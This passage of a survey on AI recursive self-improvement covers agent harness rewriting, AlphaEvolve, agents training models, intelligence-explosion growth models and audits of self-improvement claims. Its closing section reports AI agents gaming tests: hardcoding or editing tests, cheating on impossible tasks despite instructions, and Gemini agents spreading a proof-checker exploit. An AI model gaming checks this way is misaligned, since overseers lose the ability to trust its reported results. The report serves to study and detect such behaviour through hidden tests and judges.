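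When a run fails in Recuris, a separate agent works out whether the skills, the goal list, the rule for supplying skills or the checkers were at fault, then rewrites the faulty parts. Recuris adopts the new version only if it fixes the failed tasks without lowering performance on a separate set of tasks. The weights, the tools, the repair agent and the acceptance test stay fixed.

On a retail customer service benchmark, Recuris raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 58.3% to 76.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 72.4% to 87.9%. It helped in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark. These figures compare agents with and without Recuris, so they don't separate the benefit of the system's own rewrites from that of the memory design, which people created.

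The best evidence for the repair process is that fuller records improve diagnosis. The repairing agent identified the faulty part 64.8% of the time when it had a full record of goals, skills and results, compared with 13.0% when it knew only whether the task had succeeded. Li and Li's agents also did better with factory logs than with scores alone.

Other systems can change more. The agent in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) can rewrite its harness's entire source code, including the instructions, the tools and how it manages context. It also keeps notes on earlier changes. The model stays fixed, along with a small program that calls it, runs commands and records each run. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the improvement procedure.

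The more freedom agents have to rewrite code, the more versions there are to test. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the source code as evidence, since a reviewer can inspect a change before running it. The paper acknowledges that inspection can't establish whether the new agent will perform better.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing

An agent can also contribute to AI development without changing its own code, by improving the software and chips used to train models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that does this. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each version. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

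1. It takes a program from its database, along with other past programs and their scores.
2. A Gemini model reads them and writes a change to the program.
3. The evaluator runs the new version, starting with easy tests so that weak versions fail cheaply.
4. The new version enters the database with its score.

The database keeps a variety of good programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too soon. Gemini's weights, the evaluator and the rules of the search stay fixed during a run, but the model may propose new instructions to accompany the programs.

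Novikov and colleagues also tested a version with no evolution, which gave the model the same starting program every time. This is close to the best-of-N control that the stent study lacked. With the same computing budget, the full system did clearly better on two mathematical problems, so building on earlier results helped more than making many separate attempts.

One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if some of its processors are idle. The program gives each machine a score of

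−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 GB gets a score of −3, because the job takes half of each. A machine with 4 free processors and 80 GB scores −5.8, because the job would take half its processors but only a tenth of its memory. The scheduler prefers the first machine, where the job uses both resources evenly. Google tested the rule in a simulator and then adopted it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

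AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a program used to train Gemini. The program became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The program must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could not save more than that. The work took days of engineers' time instead of months, which may be worth more than the 1%.

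In a third result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips. This was a smaller gain than it sounds, because other design software independently found the same saving later in the design process.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips, and that one of its unusual circuit designs has gone into the hardware. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory in two days, a job that had taken people months. These gains can help train later Gemini models, and a better Gemini can improve AlphaEvolve. But engineers still choose the problems, write the evaluators and decide what to adopt.

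### Agents that run training experiments

AutoResearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, applies a similar loop to model training. Its agents work on nanochat, Karpathy's software for building a small chat model cheaply, and use a single graphics chip. An agent proposes a change to the training, makes it, runs the experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups AutoResearch with methods that improve a candidate solution without changing the agent.

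In the tuning study by Ferreira and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a similar loop when it edited the training code directly. Editing the code gave it far more freedom than TPE, which could tune only 14 settings, but its result was no better.

Training a useful assistant takes longer and has no single score. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to ten agents, each using a different leading model. All ten started from the same NVIDIA base model with 30 billion weights. A base model has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and this one didn't even stop when its answers were complete. Each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours (one is a graphics chip running for an hour) and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit.

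All ten produced a working assistant. Huang and colleagues compared them with NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own assistant built from the same base model, by calculating

progress = 100 × (agent's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score)

If the base model scored 20 on a test and NVIDIA Instruct scored 60, a model trained by an agent would close 75% of the gap by scoring 50. Across 12 benchmarks, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra closed a median of 76% of the gap. The other nine models closed between 32% and 57%.

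People also compared answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. NVIDIA Instruct came first, with a rating of 1,182 to the Astra-trained model's 1,161. The two were level after an adjustment for answer length and formatting. NVIDIA Instruct ran with its reasoning mode off, so the agents had not matched its best performance.

The agents used mostly standard methods. Every agent trained its model on public examples of instructions and good answers, and six then trained it to favour better answers over worse ones. The agents spent much of their time dealing with memory errors and full storage, and waiting for chips. More computing time didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its model got 59 of 60 questions right on a test the agent had written. People preferred that model to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

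### Training on users' votes

In the next stage, each agent received between 213 and 276 of its model's comparisons, with the questions, both answers and the votes. It then had three more days and another 500 GPU-hours to improve the model. Eight of the ten models narrowed their gap to NVIDIA Instruct in the adjusted ratings, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. A 28-point gain would raise a model's share of the votes against an evenly matched opponent from 50% to about 54%.

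If each model had been equally likely to gain or lose ground, eight or more of the ten would have gained about 5% of the time. But all ten gaps depend on the same rating for NVIDIA Instruct, so an error in that rating would move them all in the same direction. The agents also had extra training time, and no control group got that time without the votes. The ratings probably improved, but we can't tell from the study how much the votes contributed.

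Some agents learned more about what people liked than about what made an answer good. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and encouraged its model to write more. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made the largest gain, 172 points, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Its earlier answers had often been too short, so some of the extra length was probably useful. The model trained by Step gained 98 points with almost no change in length.

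Benchmark results changed little. The median model closed another two percentage points of the gap, and the Astra-trained model remained the best, at 87%. Models that gained more in the ratings did not tend to gain more on the benchmarks.

The instructions hadn't mentioned safety, and the results on it were mixed. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a higher score is worse. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash rose from 2.6 to 24.5, even though people now rated it more highly. Three other models became safer on the same test. Developers who train on votes therefore need to measure safety separately.

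The agents changed another model's weights, but their own weights, their harness and the rules of the contest stayed fixed. For this to become a self-improving loop, the models they trained would have to run the next round of training, and those models were far weaker than the agents' own. Each agent had only one run, so the study can't show how reliably any of them would repeat its result.

### Learning which experiments to try

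An agent that trains models has to decide which change is worth an expensive experiment. Lin and colleagues' system, LM2LM, trains a language model to make better choices. Reinforcement learning would normally require a real experiment for every proposal. Training one model with 486 million weights takes about 45 GPU-hours, and the researchers estimate that a typical set-up would need 25,600 such runs:

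25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

That would cost over $16 million. Slow simulators create the same problem for engineers who want to train a model on their results.

LM2LM replaces most of the experiments with predictions. A proposer model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests changes to how a small language model is built or trained. GPT-6 Sol then predicts how much each change would help, based on the results of 100 real experiments included in its prompt. These predictions are used as rewards to train the proposer. The reward also favours variety and penalises repeated or unusable proposals.

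The proposer could learn to make suggestions that GPT-6 Sol overrates. LM2LM therefore pauses training three times to run real experiments on some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rates highest. It adds the results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt, so a change that looked good but failed should get a lower reward later. By default, LM2LM scores about 24,600 proposals with 200 real experiments, including the first 100.

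Without these checks, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. It had overrated one change to the training of nanochat models, and by the halfway point that change appeared in 79% of the proposals for those models. With the checks, its share fell to 8%. Real experiments on randomly chosen proposals worked less well, because they could miss the ones that training was about to reinforce.

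Lin and colleagues then tested proposals with real experiments on tasks outside the training set. The table shows the results for ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | −7.9 | 70% |
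| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

On these tasks, the trained proposer had by far the highest average, mostly because of a few large gains. It beat GPT-6 Sol with past results in only 52% of direct comparisons. On diffusion language models, which work on many tokens at once, it won 72% of the comparisons. It also did well on a family of models that Lin and colleagues had kept out of its training, so it had learned more than which changes suit particular models.

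The financial saving was modest. Producing the data cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 for 300 real experiments, but training the proposer raised the total to $56,100.

LM2LM changes the weights of a model whose job is to improve other models, so it is closer to recursive self-improvement than a system that changes only a product. But that model proposed improvements only to small models trained from scratch, never to itself. LM2LM also didn't change GPT-6 Sol's weights, the agent that turned proposals into code, or the reinforcement-learning method. Lin and colleagues tested only single proposals, so they haven't shown that the trained model can run a long research project in which each experiment builds on the last.

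## Does self-improvement compound or level off?

Self-improvement compounds when each round makes further gains easier to find, and it levels off when each round finds less than the one before.

### A simple model of repeated gains

Performance gains multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. A logarithmic gain of 0.10 is an improvement of about 10.5%. Suppose the first round yields a logarithmic gain g and each later round yields k times as much as the one before. If k is below 1, the total approaches

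g / (1 − k)

With g = 0.10 and k = 0.5, this limit is 0.20. Since e^0.20 is about 1.22, the system never gets more than about 22% better than it started, however many rounds it runs. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The table shows performance as a multiple of the starting level, with g = 0.10.

| k | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
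| 0.9 | 1.51 | 2.41 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 7.39 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.84 | 307 | none |

After five rounds, a process with k = 0.9, which eventually levels off, looks fairly similar to one with k = 1.1, which accelerates, so a short experiment may not be enough to distinguish them.

Some measured gains have shrunk much faster than that. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a system called ECG-RSI that gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. Each later gain was less than a quarter of the one before. But k need not stay constant, and a new method could raise it again.

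### The growth model behind the "intelligence explosion"

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less. They borrow a model from the economics of innovation:

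dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Chan and colleagues assume that E grows in proportion to A once AI does all the research. For example, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

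The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. In the long run, each doubling of research labour brings r doublings of software quality, and under full automation, each doubling of quality also doubles the labour. So if r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows but, in this model, never stops. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the same threshold. According to the paper, AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

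Published estimates of r are mostly above 1 but very uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, reviewed earlier estimates and found an explosion plausible but the evidence inconclusive.

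The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. They also leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r. One set measures research labour by the number of people who published papers in a field, which is only a rough guide to the work done.

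### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate then rises as A^0.39, so each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

This timing depends on more than r, so an r above 1 can mean either a slow or a sudden acceleration. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which gives an r of 1.25, not far below the 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' calculation. But with those values each doubling takes 95% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up takes over six years. This is only an illustration, because *GATE*'s figures describe research spending rather than labour.

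If the 17-month sum continued forever, it would converge on about 19 months, when software quality would become infinite. Nobody expects this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that the result comes from treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement happens in cycles, such as designing and training a new model. Infinite growth in a finite time would require infinitely many cycles, so their length would have to shrink towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a fixed time, quality can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

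Cycle length also matters long before that point. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but they note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers could keep up the pace by improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training faster. Nobody knows how much either approach can help, so 17 months is probably too short an estimate even if the value of r is right.

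Ord also points out that this kind of model covers increases in the amount of AI labour but not in its intelligence. A system that could also make its researchers more intelligent might progress faster than the model predicts.

### Can a model learn from its own output?

One argument for levelling off is that a model can't learn new facts about the world from text it wrote itself. If it also judges that text, it may become more confident in its mistakes. In a self-play experiment described by Chen and colleagues, a model's own judge accepted 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

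Outside checks get around this by adding information. A test that half of all attempts pass provides one bit per attempt, the same as a coin toss. A test that only one attempt in 1,000 passes provides about 0.01 bits on average, so a model learns slowly from problems it almost never solves. Computation can help even without new facts. The rules of arithmetic determine the product of two large numbers, but a model may need many steps to work it out. Training on the checked result can make similar problems easier.

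A related worry is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Suppose one in 1,000 training examples describes a rare disease, and a model learns to reproduce each kind of example at exactly its original frequency. It then writes 1,000 new examples to train its successor. The chance that none of them describes the disease is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If that happens, no later model in the chain can recover it. After five generations, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 73%.

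Keeping the real data prevents this. If every generation trains on the original 1,000 examples as well as 1,000 new ones, at least one in every 2,000 examples is always about the disease. A verifier that checks the new examples can remove false statements about the disease, but it can't restore the topic once the model has stopped writing about it.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated training in a working business. Its customer-service model, with 31 billion weights, handled real conversations for a food-delivery company and then trained on corrections of its own failures. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The figure for GPT-5.4, the model it was replacing, was 4.60%. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above.

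The company's model had help achieving this. A more powerful outside model found the failures and wrote the corrections, engineers repaired faulty tools, and a person approved each release. The training method also mattered. Jiang and colleagues had the model compare its own decision with the one it would make if it knew the correction. Ordinary supervised training on the same corrections made the model break down. Another method taught it to pass customers to a human immediately, and it then handled only 15.1% of simulated cases correctly. The study is good evidence that repeated training on a model's own experience can work with outside help, but it doesn't show that the gains would continue without that help.

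### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, its gains should stop once that ability is fully reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that this is largely all the training does. The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt at each problem, but when both had many attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more.

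Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about five of them on a first attempt, but about 99 with 100 attempts at each. After training, it might solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never. Its score on a first attempt rises from 5 to 60, while its score with 100 attempts falls from 99 to 60. The model is far more useful, but it has lost some of the variety that further training could have used.

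Later work disputes how general this is. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for longer on a wider mix of tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Cai and colleagues' equation solvers provide evidence for both views, since reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's success on new equations, given eight attempts, but lowered the larger model's. The effect seems to depend on the model, the tasks and the length of training.

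More reliable steps can also amount to a new ability in practice. Even a small rise in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that can finish a week-long project can do things the original model couldn't, even if that model could already do each step.

Broader trends are consistent with a large effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capability. The best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers started to rely more on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, because developers also changed much else.

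### Verification, computing power and slow tasks

Self-improvement also needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it depended on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules.

AI research is easier to check than most other work. An agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result, whereas biology may need slow and expensive laboratory experiments. This suggests that improvement could continue in coding and AI research while levelling off elsewhere. But some of the most important decisions in AI research, such as which problem to work on, have no quick test.

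Computing power could become a limit too. Chan and colleagues report that one analysis rules out a software-driven explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. More AI researchers would then share the same chips, so each could run few experiments. But small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, and AI researchers might find better ways to make these predictions. LM2LM replaced most of its experiments with predictions, but it still needed real ones to correct the errors. Nobody has yet published enough data on developers' experiments to settle the question.

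A few slow tasks can limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI made 90% of research instant and the other 10% took as long as before, research would be only ten times faster. Further gains would have to come from automating that 10%. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automation advances quickly enough to overcome such bottlenecks, but the model assumes that hardware research is automated as well as software research. AlphaEvolve's small effect on Gemini's total training time is a real example of this limit.

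### Why a better product doesn't prove a better improver

A system can get better without getting better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues describe two versions of an agent, A and B. Any improver, good or bad, would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one appears eight times as effective, even if the two improvers are identical. Conversely, an excellent improver may seem to have stopped working because the agent is close to a perfect score and has little left to gain.

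In a fair test, researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting agent and budget, then compare the resulting agents. To show compounding, they would have to repeat this with successive improvers and find that the later improver's advantage keeps growing.

Scores can rise even when nothing has improved. Suppose a program tests 99 useless changes, one after another, and keeps any that beats the best score so far. Because scores vary by chance, it will keep about four on average, and the best score will rise by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the standard deviation is two percentage points, the best score will rise by about five points, and that gain will disappear on a fresh test.

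### What 114 studies tested

Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for work on recursive self-improvement up to 17 October 2026. They found 114 studies that built and tested an improving system. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving.

| Evidence in the 90 studies | Studies |
|---|---|
| Any test of the final system beyond the tasks used to develop it | 81 (90%) |
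| A test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 (60%) |
| At least two complete reruns of the process, each tested separately | 20 (22%) |

Twenty-six of the 90 claimed that the system had become better at improving itself. Most of these offered some comparison, but only four ran an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four. In one of these, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system, compared with 4.9 for the original. The fourth, STOP, had mixed results, as its improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

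Another system, AIDE², gave an inconclusive result. Two agents, one discovered by AIDE² and one designed by people, each ran three times as the improver from the same starting point. The systems they produced scored 0.780 and 0.782. Better improvers seem possible, but these few comparisons don't establish a trend over many rounds.

A language model did most of the audit's first classification, and people checked only part of it. In a random sample, a third reader settled 177 disagreements between the model and a human, and sided with the human in 174. Of the 22 studies in that sample presented as recursive self-improvement, only 45% tested the final system on fully separate tasks, so the 60% in the table is probably too high.

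The audit also collected 24 studies in which gains carried over to outside tests only partly or not at all. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it used during development, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two separate software benchmarks. Longer runs could also lower scores. One system, DataFoundry, scored 66.1 on finance tasks after two rounds and 58.3 after a third.

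### SelfImprove-Bench and transfer to new tasks

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer directly. It tested three systems that change an agent's instructions, memory or code but not the model's weights. ACE keeps a growing set of written advice, AHE revises the agent's prompt, tools and harness, and HyperAgents can rewrite the whole code repository, including the code that makes improvements. Each system practised on one of six games and revised itself after each new task. The researchers then compared the original and revised agents on tasks increasingly unlike the practice tasks.

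| Test after practice | Combinations of system and game that improved |
|---|---|
| Tasks already seen | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game needing the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game needing a different main skill (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

Gains usually held up within a game but often did not carry over to another. In the game Combat, HyperAgents improved its score from 0.597 to 1.433 on new tasks and from 0.233 to 1.314 on harder ones. All three systems got slightly worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine, but practice on Hero helped them at Sweepmine. Two of the games had only five test tasks each, so small changes there mean little.

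The systems also didn't change how they improve themselves. Xu and colleagues examined 915 changes that the final agents had kept, and none affected the improver, although HyperAgents was free to change it. When they explicitly allowed an agent to revise its improver in a separate experiment on Combat, 21% to 45% of the changes it kept did so, depending on the model. With one DeepSeek model, the agent scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the improver stayed fixed. This is only weak evidence that improving the improver can help, because it comes from a single game and the experiment didn't compare the old and new improvers from the same starting point.

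### What AI developers measure

AI developers have the most relevant data, because they use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. According to a later Anthropic figure cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

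Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people judge such effects poorly.

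Controlled tests give clearer results on narrower work. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. The goal and the tests were fixed in advance, so the result shows how well Claude carries out research that someone else has defined.

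A second experiment gave Claude agents more freedom by letting them choose their own hypotheses and experiments. Their task was to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

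OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments per active researcher than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

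### From faster staff to faster progress

Making researchers four times as fast speeds up AI progress by less than four times, because experiments still take time and chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour would have to speed up about fivefold for overall progress to double. The post calculates that Anthropic's own estimate implied a speedup of about 40-fold.

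If progress grows as a fixed power of labour speed, a fourfold speed-up in labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast on the first estimate and 1.3 times on the second. Either would be a substantial acceleration for a company, but neither shows that the acceleration compounds. For it to compound, each new generation of models would have to produce a further speed-up large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

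### Who expects acceleration, and who doubts it

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, think an explosion is a serious possibility. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. They also calculate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level models needed no more computing power than today's. Running that many would leave no computing power for customers, and the estimate assumes there would be enough useful work for them all. They acknowledge that productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

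Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because all the capabilities it measures are still following their past trends. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time, as the similar early results for k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 show. Anthropic also says a stall could come from shortages of chips and electricity, or from a lack of the kind of research judgment that more training can't produce.

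Other researchers have been more doubtful. In a survey cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines matching people at all tasks. The survey predates most of the recent progress in coding agents, but in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee on real tasks from its own staff.

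Much of the disagreement is about research judgment. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, which AI can already make, so progress could compound even if people still chose the direction. It also has early evidence that Claude's judgment is improving. Anthropic asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A second model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the test covered only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers overall. OpenAI's figures also suggest a gap in judgment, since high-level planning is still only a tiny share of its agents' output. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March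 2028.

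## What goes wrong when agents optimise a flawed measure?

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It can happen even when every part of the software works as intended.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for the lightest steel rod, one metre long, that can hold up 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car. The simulator checks that the stress stays below 200 megapascals, but it leaves out buckling, in which a slender rod bows sideways and collapses. A rod 8 mm thick passes. If its ends can pivot, a real rod buckles at a load of

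π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of steel (200,000 megapascals), L is the length, and I is π/64 times the fourth power of the thickness. For the 8 mm rod this comes to about 400 newtons, or 4% of the load. A rod that could do the job would have to be about 18 mm thick and contain five times as much steel, so the flawed score ranks it far behind.

If the error affects a single run, the engineer who spots it has to discard only one design. If developers train a model on the same scores, the model will learn to propose thin rods for every job. An agent that can edit its own tests may also remove a buckling check that the engineer adds later.

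Searching harder can make the problem worse. When the errors in a score are random, a longer search finds more designs that score well by luck, but it usually finds better designs too. But the rod simulator consistently overrates the thinnest rods most, so searching harder leads to a worse rod. The stent researchers closed several loopholes by fixing their score and limits in advance, but nobody can list every failure that a simulation leaves out.

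### How often do agents game their tests?

Most measurements of this problem come from programming, where an agent can pass a test by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, or may be able to edit the test file. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that makes both easy. They observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and some misaligned behaviour (acting against the developers' or users' intentions) by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.

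Rates of cheating are clearer on impossible tasks, because an agent can't pass them any other way. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for two models.

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about hacking | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
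| Using a graphical interface, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a graphical interface, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less, and the instruction usually reduced hacking, though Opus 4.6 hacked more with it on the graphical tasks. Agents probably cheat less on ordinary work, since most of it has an honest solution, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, a rate of 20% after an explicit instruction shows that instructions alone don't prevent hacking.

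An exploit can also spread between agents. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical problems, told them not to cheat and warned that it would detect any attempt. According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the others learned of it through their shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, they began using invalid proofs to get the remaining problems accepted as solved.

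In Constantin (2026), *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, 14% of the agents cheated by using a flaw, including 5% that resisted at first and gave in after others had pulled ahead. Another 24% refused to use the flaw, and some of these reported the cheating through a complaints channel. The remaining 62% never noticed the flaw, which is the main reason the overall rate of cheating looks low. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 14 (37%) used it. The complaints suggest that agents can help people find exploits, as long as they have somewhere to report them and someone reads the reports.

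### Hidden tests and independent judges

Developers can score an agent's work with tests the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents one set of tests to work with and keeps another for the final score. The tasks require complete systems of 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code, from a program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. If an agent's program passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, the 25-point gap is the measure of reward hacking.

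This gap shows that the visible score was too high but not why, since an honest attempt with bugs can also pass weak tests and fail stronger ones. Many of the apparent hacks in *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, were such attempts. The group couldn't produce a high rate of reward hacking in any reinforcement-learning run it could feasibly study. This is some evidence that training doesn't always lead to reward hacking, but developers train on a far larger scale.

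Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting when agents cheat: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model that judged the agent's work. They checked the methods against human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. The programming problems were fairly short, however, and a shortcut may be harder for a judge to detect in 100,000 lines of code. Hidden tests are still useful because a developer needs to know when a program doesn't work, whether or not the agent cheated.

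Restricting what the agent can change prevents some hacks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tests models in a harness and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that both limit the agent's permissions. In the planning mode, for example, the agent can read files but not change them. But an agent that can't edit a test file can still write a program that fits only the tests it can see.

An independent simulation can serve as the hidden test for an engineering design. A separate buckling calculation would rule out the 8 mm rod, and the more detailed model was the test for the stent. Such a check works only if it includes the failure that the first simulation left out, and it stops being independent once developers use it repeatedly to choose between designs.

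### When training reinforces the exploit

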